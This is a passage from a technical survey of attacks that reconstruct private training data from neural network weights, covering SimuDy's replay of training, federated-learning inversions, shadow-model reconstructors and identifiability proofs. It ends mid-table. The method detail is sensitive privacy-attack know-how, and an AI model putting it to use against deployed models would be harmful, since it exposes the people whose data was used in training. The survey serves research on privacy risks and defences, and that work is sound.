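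A second weight is enough to exclude both false solutions. If the network predicts $wx + b$, with $b$ also starting at zero, the same training ends at $w = 0.30$ and $b = 0.15$. The values of $x$ that give the right $w$ are now 2, 3 and −5, but they give 0.15, 0.10 and −0.06 for $b$, so only $x = 2$ fits both weights. A prior could also exclude the false solutions, such as knowing that $x$ lies between 0 and 2.5. For a set of photographs, SimuDy relies on millions of weights and a preference for smooth images, but neither guarantees that every false solution is excluded.

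The example uses the squared gap because the direction of a single number is only its sign, so a cosine loss would be useless. With two weights, a cosine loss works because the final weights point along $(2, 1)$, and no other $x$ gives that direction.

### Passing a gradient back through training

In the example, a formula for $w_2$ gave the slope directly. A real network has no such formula, so the attacker has to get the slope from the replay itself. In the first row of the table, $x = 1$ and $w_1 = 0.1$. Raising $x$ slightly changes $w_2$ in two ways:

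- It changes the second step directly. With $w_1$ held at 0.1, $w_2$ rises by 0.08 times the change in $x$.
- It changes the first step, so $w_1$ rises by 0.1 times the change in $x$. The second step passes on 0.9 of any change in $w_1$, so this adds 0.09.

The total is 0.17, as in the table. Software does the same bookkeeping for a long run. Write $g(\theta_t, \hat x)$ for the gradient at step $t$, and $a_t$ for the rate at which the loss changes with the weights at that step. The calculation begins at the end of the run, where the loss gives $a_T$ directly (here $T$ counts steps), and goes backwards:

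$$a_t = a_{t+1} - \eta\, a_{t+1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}(\theta_t, \hat x), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\hat x} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \hat x}(\theta_t, \hat x)$$

The total-variation penalty adds its own slope, which can be computed without replaying training. Researchers call this procedure unrolled differentiation because it treats the whole loop of training steps as one long formula. Each term differentiates a gradient, as in gradient inversion, but there is one term for every training step.

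The calculation can also run forwards, tracking how each pixel value affects the weights, and then it doesn't need the earlier steps. But this requires a separate calculation for each pixel value, and 60 CIFAR-10 images have 184,320 of them. The backward version handles them all in one sweep. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, showed that this sweep takes time of the same order as the training run.

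This method needs a lot of memory. The backward formula uses the weights from every step, starting with the last, but the replay computes them starting with the first, so the attacker has to store them. One copy of ResNet-18's weights takes about 45 megabytes at ordinary precision, so 1,000 steps would need 45 gigabytes. The standard software also stores the output of every layer for every image in every step. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate that this direct approach would need terabytes even for a small network trained on MNIST.

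Tian and colleagues use the direct approach and name memory as one of SimuDy's main limits. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, doubling the number of images doubles the number of training steps, so memory use grows with both. Their memory use rose about fivefold when they went from 20 to 120 images.

There are several ways to save memory:

- Maclaurin and colleagues ran training backwards from the final weights, recomputing each earlier state instead of storing it. They had to save the digits that rounding would otherwise destroy. Their method works for gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, but plain gradient descent can't be reversed in this way.
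- REPLAY, the method of Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and retrains from the nearest one whenever it needs another. For a run of 1,024 steps, it would need about 20 saved states and the computing time of about 11 training runs. *GUILD* (2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations to collect for imitation learning, uses it to measure how each one affects the trained model.
- *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (2023) differentiates through only part of the run, in a window that it moves at random. This is cheaper, but each update ignores the effect that the images had outside the window.

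REPLAY gives the exact gradient, so it should let SimuDy handle longer runs if the attacker has enough time. But Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients through ordinary training runs were often infinite or useless, which more memory would not fix. The one-weight example shows how this can happen. At $x = -5$, each step multiplies a change in the weight by −1.5, so after 100 such steps the change would be about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times larger. Engstrom and colleagues solve the problem by redesigning the training to be smoother, but an attacker can't do that, because the replay has to imitate training that the developer has already finished. Clipping helps, and the small size of the training sets that Tian and colleagues attacked probably does too.

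### Testing the design choices

Tian and colleagues tested three of their design choices on CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18. With 20 training images, the reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.314 with the cosine loss and 0.244 with the Euclidean distance. Better tuning might narrow this gap, because the Euclidean loss varied so much during the search that its step size needed careful adjustment.

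Geiping and colleagues argued for the cosine because the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries information about the image. This argument less clearly applies to a whole run, because the distance that the weights travel also depends on the data. But the cosine still helps an attacker who slightly misjudges the learning rate, because it ignores the resulting error in the length of the weight change.

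The total-variation penalty had a larger effect:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Average SSIM, 20 images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 |
| 0.0005 | 0.256 |
| 0.002 | 0.314 |
| 0.05 | 0.226 |

The weights alone give a noticeably worse result than the weights and the prior together. The strongest penalty made the images blurry and shifted their colours, but they scored higher than images made with no penalty, which is another reason not to rely on SSIM alone. An attacker couldn't choose $\alpha$ from this table, because computing the scores requires the real images.

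Tian and colleagues compared starting the search from noise with starting it from unrelated photographs. When it started from a photograph, the search recovered the main object but kept traces of the photograph's background. One reconstructed cat had too bright a background because the starting image showed a white dog. Tian and colleagues suggest that a classifier makes little use of backgrounds, so its weights hold less information about them.

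Runkel and colleagues didn't use the starting weights, and they got their starting photographs back almost unchanged. In SimuDy, the objects moved to match the training images, which suggests that the starting weights add information. But the two studies also used different networks, and Tian and colleagues show the comparison for only a few images.

They report no test of the attack without clipping, and none that compares fixed batches with reshuffled ones.

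### Earlier uses of replayed training

Researchers replayed training to attack federated averaging before SimuDy. Geiping and colleagues replayed the client's steps with the same dummy images in every epoch, as SimuDy does. Dimitrov and colleagues gave each epoch its own copy of the dummy images, so a client with 50 images and 10 epochs required 500 dummy images. Each copy then affects only one step, which makes the search easier.

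A client sees the same images in every epoch, though their order may change, so the average image must be the same in each epoch. To keep its copies of the images consistent, the attack penalises any difference in this average between epochs. At the end, it matches the copies across epochs and averages them, which removes much of the noise.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested the attack on small, untrained convolutional networks and clients with 50 images in batches of five. The images came from CIFAR-100 or FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. The table gives the share of images that each attack recovered when the attacker knew how many images each class had. They counted an image as recovered if its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score based on the squared error of the pixels, passed a fixed threshold.

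| Client's training | No replay | Replay, same dummy images every epoch | Replay, separate dummy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, 1 epoch | 37.7% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| FEMNIST, 10 epochs | 8.3% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 epoch | 7.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 epochs | 0.4% | 15.7% | 58.8% |

When clients trained longer locally, an attack that treated the update as one gradient recovered less of their data, while an attack that simulated the training steps recovered more. Dimitrov and colleagues think this is because each image contributes to the update many times. But their attack recovered only 12.2% of the CIFAR-100 images when clients used batches of one image, which meant 500 steps. On FEMNIST, the share of images it recovered fell from 65.5% to 38.4% by the eleventh round of federated training.

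Dimitrov and colleagues got poor results on CIFAR-100 with shared dummy images, which SimuDy also uses. SimuDy may do better because it runs for thousands of updates, while they gave each search only 200.

Replay also made the attack take 17 times as long at 100 steps on FEMNIST. The later attack *NL-SME* (2025) avoids replay and computes only two gradients per update, however many steps the client took.

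Dataset distillation uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Maclaurin and colleagues optimised the pixels of a training set before the problem had a name. They started from ten blank images, one for each digit, and changed the pixels until a classifier trained on them did well on other digits. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) named the problem and wrote the trained weights as a differentiable function of the artificial images.

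Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, came closest to SimuDy. They trained many networks on the real data and saved the weights after every epoch. Their search picks a saved point, trains from it for a few steps on the artificial images, and compares the result with a later point in the same real run. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the squared distance that the real run covered. This loss worked better than the cosine, in contrast to what Tian and colleagues found, possibly because the division removes the differences in scale that made the plain Euclidean loss hard to use.

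The method saves memory by replaying only short segments, but it needs many saved runs. *TGDD* (2025) reports storing 200. An attacker usually has only the initial and final weights of a single run. Intermediate checkpoints would let the attacker divide the replay into shorter pieces that need less memory.

Distillation also shows that matching weights may not prove that the real training data has been recovered, because a few artificial images can have much of the same effect. Cazenavette and colleagues trained networks to 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 artificial images, ten per class, compared with 85% for the full set of 50,000 real images.

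Runkel and colleagues generalise reconstruction as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The inner problem finds the weights that minimise the training loss on the dummy data. The outer problem adjusts the data until those weights match the real ones. If the inner problem has reached its minimum, implicit differentiation can compute the outer gradient from that point alone, without storing the optimisation steps that led there.

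Implicit differentiation requires the minimum to be locally unique, but a network with more weights than data usually has many minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Runkel and colleagues also point out that the outer problem can collapse to a trivial solution. An image that the final network already classifies with near-perfect confidence produces almost no gradient at the final weights, so a dummy set made of copies of that image satisfies the condition for a minimum. In SimuDy, those copies would also have to move the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_f$, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

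Unrolled differentiation can also be used in bilevel problems to approximate the derivative at the minimum. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) showed why the error of this approximation can grow over the first steps before it shrinks. SimuDy avoids this error because it needs the derivative of a finite run, which unrolling gives exactly, apart from rounding.

### What the attacker has to know

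In the main experiments, Tian and colleagues gave the attacker almost everything about the training except the images, their individual labels and the order of the batches. They then removed some of this knowledge:

| What the attacker needs | If the attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|
| The network's design, loss function and training method | Not tested |
| The exact starting and final weights | Not tested |
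| The number of epochs | Not tested |
| The batch size and learning rate | Guess the batch size and search for a learning rate |
| The number of training images | Use too many dummy images |
| The number of images in each class | SimuDy assumes equal numbers |
| The resolution of the images | Not tested |

To find a learning rate, the attacker tries several values, updates the dummy images 50 times with each, and keeps the value with the lowest loss. The loss after these 50 updates was a good predictor of final image quality. The real training used batches of 20, but guesses of 12 and 32 worked about as well with a suitable learning rate. A wrong batch size changes the number of steps per epoch, and a different learning rate can compensate for much of that. Dimitrov and colleagues' attack was similarly tolerant of wrong guesses. When it assumed ten epochs and the client had run five, with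 the same total number of steps, it recovered 55.8% of the FEMNIST images instead of 63.1%.

Underestimating the number of training images is worse than overestimating it. Tian and colleagues trained a network on 40 images and attacked it with 20 dummy images. The loss stayed around 0.2, whereas good reconstructions had losses below 0.1, and some of the results looked like two training images merged into one.

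With 60 dummy images, the loss fell to about 0.08 and the attack recovered the 40 real images. The other 20 dummies turned into meaningless pictures that had little effect on the weights. Each one's gradients, summed over the replay, had a length between 0.22 and 0.84, compared with 1.12 to 1.95 for the dummies that matched real images. An attacker could therefore discard the extra images without seeing the training set.

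Unequal class sizes are a more serious problem, because real data sets are rarely balanced and SimuDy never corrects its labels. Dimitrov and colleagues estimate the class counts from the weights of the last layer. For clients that trained on 50 FEMNIST images for 10 epochs in batches of five, they got about five labels wrong on average, and the share of recovered images fell from 65.5% to 48.5%.

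The starting weights are the hardest requirement to do without. When a developer fine-tunes a public model, most of these weights are already public, but not necessarily all. To adapt a classifier to new classes, developers usually replace its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and they have no reason to publish its initial weights.

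## What simulated training has recovered, and how far it reaches

Tian and colleagues tested SimuDy mostly on ResNet-18 networks that they had fine-tuned on 20 to 120 CIFAR-10 images. They report that it recovered nearly all the images from sets of 20 or 50, and about 80 from a set of 120. This was a large improvement on the earlier work of Loo and colleagues, who recovered only a few images of limited quality from a fine-tuned ResNet-18. Many developers, however, fine-tune on thousands of examples, far more than in these tests.

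### Simple networks and ResNets

SimuDy also did better on the networks that suit the older attacks. On a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained from random weights on 100 images, its reconstructions averaged an SSIM of 0.337, compared with 0.143 for Buzaglo and colleagues' attack and 0.138 for Loo and colleagues' attack. With only 20 training images, which the network had to classify as animals or vehicles, SimuDy scored 0.538, Loo and colleagues' attack 0.354, and Haim and colleagues' original attack 0.228.

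The size of this lead is a little surprising, because gradients in networks like these keep almost the same direction throughout training. Either the small changes in direction matter a lot, or SimuDy benefits from its penalty on abrupt differences between pixels. The scores for these networks are consistent with both explanations.

The older attacks recovered almost nothing from ResNet-18, where gradients change direction much more during training. The table shows each attack's average SSIM and the memory and time SimuDy used on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

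| Training images | SimuDy | Loo and colleagues | Buzaglo and colleagues | SimuDy's memory | SimuDy's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.314 | – | 0.048 | 4.3 GB | 1.1 hours |
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 10.5 GB | 6.1 hours |
| 60 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 12.7 GB | 8.5 hours |
| 70 | 0.180 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 14.0 GB | 11.4 hours |
| 80 | 0.217 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 15.7 GB | 12.8 hours |
| 90 | 0.129 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 16.8 GB | 12.9 hours |
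| 100 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 19.0 GB | 13.7 hours |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 22.3 GB | 15.4 hours |

The smoothness penalty explains only part of SimuDy's lead here. Without it, SimuDy still scored 0.184 on 20 images, almost four times the score of Buzaglo and colleagues' attack, but that attack was at a disadvantage because it needs weight decay or very small starting weights.

SimuDy's scores clearly decline overall as the training set grows, but not steadily. The score for 80 images is higher than the score for 50, and the score for 100 is lower than the score for 120. Tian and colleagues give a single score for each size, so some of the variation may come from luck in the search or from which images they drew. A shortage of equations can't explain the decline, because even with 120 images the network has about 30 weights for every unknown pixel value. Tian and colleagues attribute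 the decline to the search, which has to separate the gradients of more images, and they add that training becomes less linear as the training set grows.

### Other networks, larger pictures and text

SimuDy works with more than one network and dataset. It scored 0.208 with a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 0.213 with the deeper ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues also show reconstructions of 64 by 64 pixel images, which have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images.

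The largest images that Tian and colleagues recovered were ten ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, from a fine-tuned vision transformer. They give no score for these. The result is hard to reconcile with that of Valadi and colleagues, who could not recover even one photograph of that size from a vision transformer's gradient, although inverting one step should be easier than inverting a whole training run. The extra loss term that Tian and colleagues use for the position embedding may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested both attacks on the same network.

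For text, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small language model, to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They then adapted SimuDy along the lines of LAMP, a gradient inversion attack that uses a language model as a prior. The 15 reconstructed sentences they show started as random words and ended up with almost all the right ones, but only five are exact. The others mostly have the words in the wrong order, which can change the meaning. For example, the training sentence "andy promised that we would go" came back as "we promised that andy would go". An attacker looking for names or rare terms would still have learned them.

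### What the scores can and can't establish

Almost all of these scores fall below the 0.4 that Haim and colleagues treat as the mark of a good reconstruction. For the ResNet trained on 120 images, even if the other 40 reconstructions scored zero, the best 80 would have averaged only about 0.18. The count of 80 recovered images therefore depends on people judging the pictures by eye. That isn't unreasonable, because noise lowers SSIM quickly and people can still recognise a frog in a noisy image, but other viewers might count differently.

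One advantage of SimuDy over the earlier attacks is that it produces as many images as the training set contains, so nobody has to select a few dozen from 100,000 candidates. However, Tian and colleagues pair each reconstruction with the most similar real image, and a larger training set offers more chances of a close match. This may be why the scores of Loo and colleagues' attack rise from 0.042 to 0.048 between 60 and 120 images, although the attack fails throughout. If a failed attack scores roughly 0.02 to 0.05, SimuDy's score of 0.314 on 20 images is well above that range, but its 0.095 on 100 images is only a little above it.

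Tian and colleagues don't compare the reconstructions with CIFAR-10 images that the network never saw. If a reconstructed truck resembled some unseen truck as closely as it resembled the training image, the match would be weak evidence of memorisation. Such a resemblance is unlikely for the clearest images, whose pose and background agree with the training image, but possible for many of the blurry ones.

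The attacker in these experiments also has advantages, above all knowing the exact starting weights, and Tian and colleagues never tried the attack without them. SimuDy still worked when the attacker guessed the batch size wrong or used too many dummy images. With 60 dummy images for 40 real ones, the 40 best matches averaged 0.230, similar to the scores when the number of images was known. But Tian and colleagues tested these gaps in the attacker's knowledge separately, and a real attacker would face them together.

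As of late 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of SimuDy and no later attack that replays training to recover examples from a network's final weights. Newer attacks, such as that of Tansley and colleagues, return to settings simple enough that the attacker doesn't need to replay training.

Memory use may be one reason. It grew by about 180 MB with each additional image, and the run with 120 images used nearly all of the card's 24 GB. At the same rate, with the same batch size and number of epochs, 1,000 images would need about 180 GB, which a server with several data-centre cards could provide. The full CIFAR-10 training set would need about 9 terabytes. Saving fewer intermediate states could reduce memory use, but there is no evidence so far that the reconstructions would still be good.

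### A network that learns to turn weights into images

Most attacks on larger fine-tuned models no longer replay training exactly. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, also simulate training, but in advance and on other people's data. They then train a second network, the reconstructor, to predict a training image from a classifier's final weights.

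Their targets are classifiers made by transfer learning, with new final layers trained on only 10 to 40 images. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains 2.56 million imitation classifiers, called shadow models, with the developer's recipe. Each one starts from fresh random weights and learns from a different small sample of images similar to the private ones. This is feasible because each run trains only a few thousand weights on a few images.
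2. The attacker trains the reconstructor on these pairs of weights and images. Its input is the weights of a shadow model's new layers, usually with a class label. Its output is one image, and the loss is low if that image is close to any one of the shadow model's training images in the class.
3. The attacker feeds the target's weights to the reconstructor.

Training the reconstructor takes up to 72 hours on one graphics card. After that, it can attack any classifier trained with the same recipe with little further computation, whereas SimuDy has to start over for each new network.

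The attacker needs to know the training recipe, the number of training images and roughly what kind of images they were, but not the random starting weights of the new layers. That removes SimuDy's most demanding requirement, at least for small last layers. An earlier attack of this type, by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes in 2022, assumed the attacker already knew all but one training example. According to Maciazek and Allison, it also failed without the exact starting weights.

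A reconstructor trained on many images can produce a plausible one whatever the weights are, so Maciazek and Allison measure how often it succeeds by chance. They count a reconstruction as a hit if it is at least as close to a training image as a typical image is to the most similar other image in the whole collection. The false-positive rate is how often a reconstruction passes the same test against a set of images the classifier was not trained on.

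To see why this matters, take an attacker who ignores the weights and always submits the same generic picture. Suppose that this picture is close enough to 5% of all images. The chance that it matches at least one of $N$ training images is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^N$$

which is 40% for 10 images and 87% for 40. Judged by hits alone, the useless attack improves as the training set grows. Its false-positive rate grows just as fast, which exposes it.

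| Target classifier | Hits, 10 images | False positives, 10 images | Hits with false positives held to 1%, 10 images | The same, 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 64% | 1.8% | 43% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 6.3% | 22% | 4.5% |
| One person's face (CelebA) | 44% | 0.3% | 39% | 4.3% |

With ten training images, the reconstructor clearly gets information from the weights. With 40, it does only about four or five times better than chance, and most of its hits under the looser threshold can't be distinguished from good guesses. For the digits and CIFAR-10, it returns only one image per class, so it could recover at most ten of the 40.

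The face classifier is the most worrying case. It learned to recognise one person from one photograph of them and nine of other people. The reconstructor had to produce the photograph of that person.

These results also conflict with a simple count of equations (the weights) and unknowns (the pixel values). The CIFAR-10 classifier's new layer has roughly 12,800 weights, while ten images contain 30,720 pixel values. Iurada and colleagues needed far more weights than pixel values to recover a training set from a last layer. The reconstructor can manage with fewer because it has learned from the shadow models what images of each class look like, and because it only has to produce a close likeness. The false-positive rate shows how often this learned prior could produce a hit without the information in the weights.

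The attack also works on a kind of classifier that had looked fairly safe. Oz and colleagues found that their attack did badly when the developer trained only one linear layer on the public model's outputs, and the digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers here have that form. With one image per class, each class's weights move mainly towards the features of its image, which gives the attack a distinct target. With four per class, they move towards a blend of the images' features, which probably explains much of the drop at 40 images.

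Maciazek and Allison found that training the classifiers with Adam instead of plain gradient descent lowered the hit rates slightly, and that the number of epochs made no clear difference between 1 and 512. Starting the new layer from larger random weights weakened the attack, but values large enough to stop it also ruined the classifier. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact source of the images. A reconstructor trained only on CIFAR-100 images still scored hits on 17% of CIFAR-10 targets, with 4.4% false positives.

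They also tested DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that provides differential privacy by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Enough noise to remove most details of the training images lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with ten images, and by slightly more than 10 points with 40.

### Finding public text that has the same effect

Morris and colleagues' attack on fine-tuned language models selects public passages to match the weight change, so it returns a substitute for the private data.

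The method computes each passage's gradient for the last layer only and compresses it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It then adds passages one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the sum of their gradients closest to the weight change. This matters because the passages that individually matched best tended to be near-copies of each other. As a result, taking the 1,000 best matches gave a news classifier with 48% accuracy, compared with 66% from random passages.

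The advantage over random text varied a lot between tasks. The table shows how models scored after training on 1,000 chosen passages. The web text score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Private data | Random public text | Chosen public text | The real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes | 40% correct | 60% correct | 88% correct |
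| Positive and negative film reviews | 55% correct | 64% correct | 81% correct |
| Web pages, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web pages, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

On the smaller Llama model, the much cruder method of choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity did about as well as the gradient method, scoring 2.63 against 2.61. On the larger model, the gradient method did better, scoring 2.30 against 2.76. So the weight change can add useful information, but part of the gain on web pages can be achieved without attacking the weights.

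The chosen text also still differs greatly from the private text in content. For the news classifier, selection reduced the distance from the real data only from 1.11 to 1.07, on a measure that compares sentence meanings. A selection made up entirely of real training articles would have scored 0.685, so the method closed about a tenth of the gap.

The risk may be greater if the private data is already in the public collection. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real articles into the pool, the selection moved closer to them as their share rose from 10% to about 90%. Any selection would improve somewhat, simply because the pool held more real articles. Still, identifying which public documents a company used is a realistic aim for an attacker, and it is close to membership inference.

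A related attack can recover private content exactly, but from a simpler kind of change. Developers sometimes correct single facts in a language model by calculating a small adjustment to its weights, without a training run. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compares the weights before and after such edits. The attacker runs a list of candidate names through the model and checks which ones produce internal activity that lines up with the weight change. The attacker then searches a list of possible questions for the one the developer used, and gets the old answer from the original model. The attack can find only names and questions on these lists, but the list of names can be long because the attacker can test a name without knowing the question.

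### Recovering facts about the data set

Some attacks try to recover properties of the training set rather than its examples. The number of training images is a natural target, since an attacker who knows it can choose the right number of dummy images. With SimuDy, this would also avoid using memory on extra dummy images.

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many images were used to fine-tune an image generator with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns an addition to each layer, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. Salama and colleagues noticed that the additions were larger when there were fewer training images. They suggest that a model overfits a small set faster, which moves its weights further.

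Their method, DSiRe, describes each layer's addition by its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The attacker fine-tunes a set of models on known numbers of images. For each layer of the target, DSiRe finds the known model with the most similar singular values, and the layers then vote on the answer. In the three tests, each fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, had one of a few possible training-set sizes:

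| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

The accuracy is well above the 17% to 20% expected from blind guessing. But in the wider ranges the possible answers were far apart, so any answer for a model trained on 37 images would have been wrong. The attacker also needs to imitate the developer's training recipe, since training for longer or with a larger learning rate would presumably make the additions larger too. Flipping some of the images horizontally during fine-tuning, a common form of augmentation, cut the accuracy in the middle test from 86% to 60%. A year later, Salama, Kahana and colleagues reported in *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights* that the method also works for other kinds of data and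 other ways of fine-tuning. They also released a benchmark of more than 3,600 fine-tuned models.

*WARP*, developed by Tzu-Heng Huang and colleagues, estimates the mix of subjects in the training data, such as 40% sports and 60% business. Like Morris and colleagues, they fill in the missing path of training with points between the starting and final weights. At 15 such points, they compute the gradients of 2,500 sample texts with known subjects and measure how far each would push the weights towards their final values. Texts on subjects that were common in the private data should push harder. The attacker also fine-tunes models on known mixtures and uses them to train a small network that turns these measurements into percentages.

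WARP estimated the share of each subject in the texts used to fine-tune BERT and GPT-2, each trained on 5,000 texts from one of four collections. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares for all subjects was off by 15.4 points for both. A simpler method, which runs a membership test on the sample texts and counts the results by subject, was off by 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2.

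WARP's average advantage did not hold on the collection with ten subjects, where the membership method beat it for both models. For GPT-2, WARP was hardly better there than guessing equal shares (an error of 6.4 points against 6.9). Without the small network, WARP was also worse than the membership method on BERT, with an error of 8.6 points. Much of its advantage therefore depends on the attacker having labelled text from the same sources and training models on it.

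WARP's error rose to 7.4 points on BERT and 12.1 on GPT-2 when Huang and colleagues replaced the invented checkpoints with real ones saved during fine-tuning. They think a smooth path makes the overall trend easier to see, because real training is noisy, with each batch pulling the weights in a slightly different direction. A crude stand-in for training may be enough to recover a summary such as a mixture, but SimuDy needs the actual steps because the details of individual images depend on them.

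Other methods describe in words what fine-tuning changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next word, over many texts, and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. For a model fine-tuned on legal contracts, legal terms would probably appear near the top. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents a small add-on that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it differs from the original. Both methods can reveal the subject of a private data set, but neither is designed to recover the documents in it.

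## Whether the weights determine the data

Having more weights than unknown pixel values does not guarantee that an attacker can recover the data by treating each weight as an equation. Many of the equations can repeat each other, and two different training sets can lead to the same weights. How often either happens depends on the network and on what the attacker knows.

### When extra weights add no information

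The clearest case is a network without an activation function. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units and CIFAR-10 images as input, it has about 3.1 million weights. Shen and colleagues showed that the KKT conditions still fix only the weighted sum of the training examples. That sum has 3,072 numbers, as many as one image. Widening the layer would not add information about the images.

For units that square their input, the conditions determine only the matrix $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i x_i^{\top}$. The examples $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give the same matrix as $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ if all four have the same label and the same $\lambda$, so the weights are consistent with either pair.

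Comparing the number of weights with the number of pixel values works better for random-features models, where Iurada and colleagues recovered the training images once the weights far outnumbered the pixel values. With far fewer weights, their searches still reached a loss of zero, but with the wrong images. Recovery also depends on nonlinear units. With linear units, an attacker could blend each image with the next one and still account for the weights, however many there were. Even for nonlinear units, Iurada and colleagues list proving that every perfect match is the real training set as an open problem.

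### Merging and splitting training examples

ReLU networks fall between these cases because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of hidden units that are active on that input, while the rest output zero. Among inputs $x$ with the same pattern, the output's gradient with respect to the weights has the form $Ax + c$, so the gradient at a weighted average of two inputs is the weighted average of their gradients.

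In a paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Refael and colleagues used this to turn one solution of the attacker's equations into others. Their merge lemma covers two examples with the same label and activation pattern. A single example can replace them:

$$x = \frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$$

Their split lemma does the reverse. Choose any direction $\nu$ and two distances $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and replace an example $x$ with

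$$x + \alpha\nu \ \text{ with coefficient } \frac{\beta\lambda}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad x - \beta\nu \ \text{ with coefficient } \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The two new examples must have the same activation pattern and predicted class as the old one. Neither move changes the sum of gradients that has to equal the weights, so the attacker's loss stays at zero. Haim and colleagues had noted that their equations were not guaranteed to have a unique solution, and the lemmas show that there are infinitely many solutions.

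Two different photographs probably seldom activate exactly the same units out of a thousand, so exact merges should be rare. A split can usually go only until some unit switches on or off, but there is no such limit in a direction $\nu$ perpendicular to every training example. At a KKT point, each first-layer unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so moving along $\nu$ changes no unit's input and no unit ever switches.

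A direction perpendicular to every training example exists whenever the examples do not span the input space, as is always the case when there are fewer examples than pixel values. Refael and colleagues proved that false training sets can then lie arbitrarily far from every real example. The false examples also lie on the margin, so an attacker who knew the margin could not use it to reject them. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, but it should extend to deeper fully connected networks because the reasoning concerns only the first layer. The experiments of Haim and colleagues meet the condition, since they used 500 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each.

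Real data may fill the whole space but be very thin in some directions. Refael and colleagues showed that examples can still move along such a direction, and that they can move farther when the data are thinner. Both lemmas also hold for a network that satisfies the equations only approximately, because moving the examples doesn't change the remaining mismatch.

However, an attacker can undo the most extreme splits. The first-layer weights show which directions the data occupy, and Tansley and colleagues restricted their search to those directions. Projecting a split pair onto them moves both copies back to the original example. This would give the wrong answer if the real data contained such balanced pairs, but that is unlikely in a set of photographs. Projection also requires that the starting weights have become negligible or that the attacker can subtract them. Splits within the occupied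 directions remain possible, but the points where units switch on or off limit them.

### An ambiguity that the starting weights can remove

A classifier with two weights and no bias shows why the starting weights matter. Its output is $w \cdot x$, and the training set is $(2, 0)$ with label 1 and $(-2, 0)$ with label $-1$. The shortest weights that give both examples a $q$ of at least 1 are $(0.5, 0)$. Now split each example by 5 in the vertical direction. This gives $(2, 5)$ and $(2, -5)$ with label 1, and $(-2, 5)$ and $(-2, -5)$ with label $-1$. The four constraints reduce to two,

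$$2w_1 + 5w_2 \geq 1, \qquad 2w_1 - 5w_2 \geq 1$$

and the shortest solution is again $(0.5, 0)$. The maximum-margin weights are therefore the same for both training sets.

Gradient descent with the logistic loss moves the weights by the learning rate times the average of $y\,x/(1+e^{q})$ over the examples. If the weights start at $(0, 0)$, both of the original examples push them in the direction $(2, 0)$. The four split examples push them in the directions $(2, 5)$ and $(2, -5)$ with equal strength, so the average push is also in the direction $(2, 0)$. Every step is identical in the two training runs, so even a complete record of the weights would not show which dataset was used.

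Suppose instead that the weights start at $(0, 0.2)$ and the learning rate is 0.1:

| Starting weights | After one step on the two examples | After one step on the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0.1, 0)$ | $(0.1, 0)$ |
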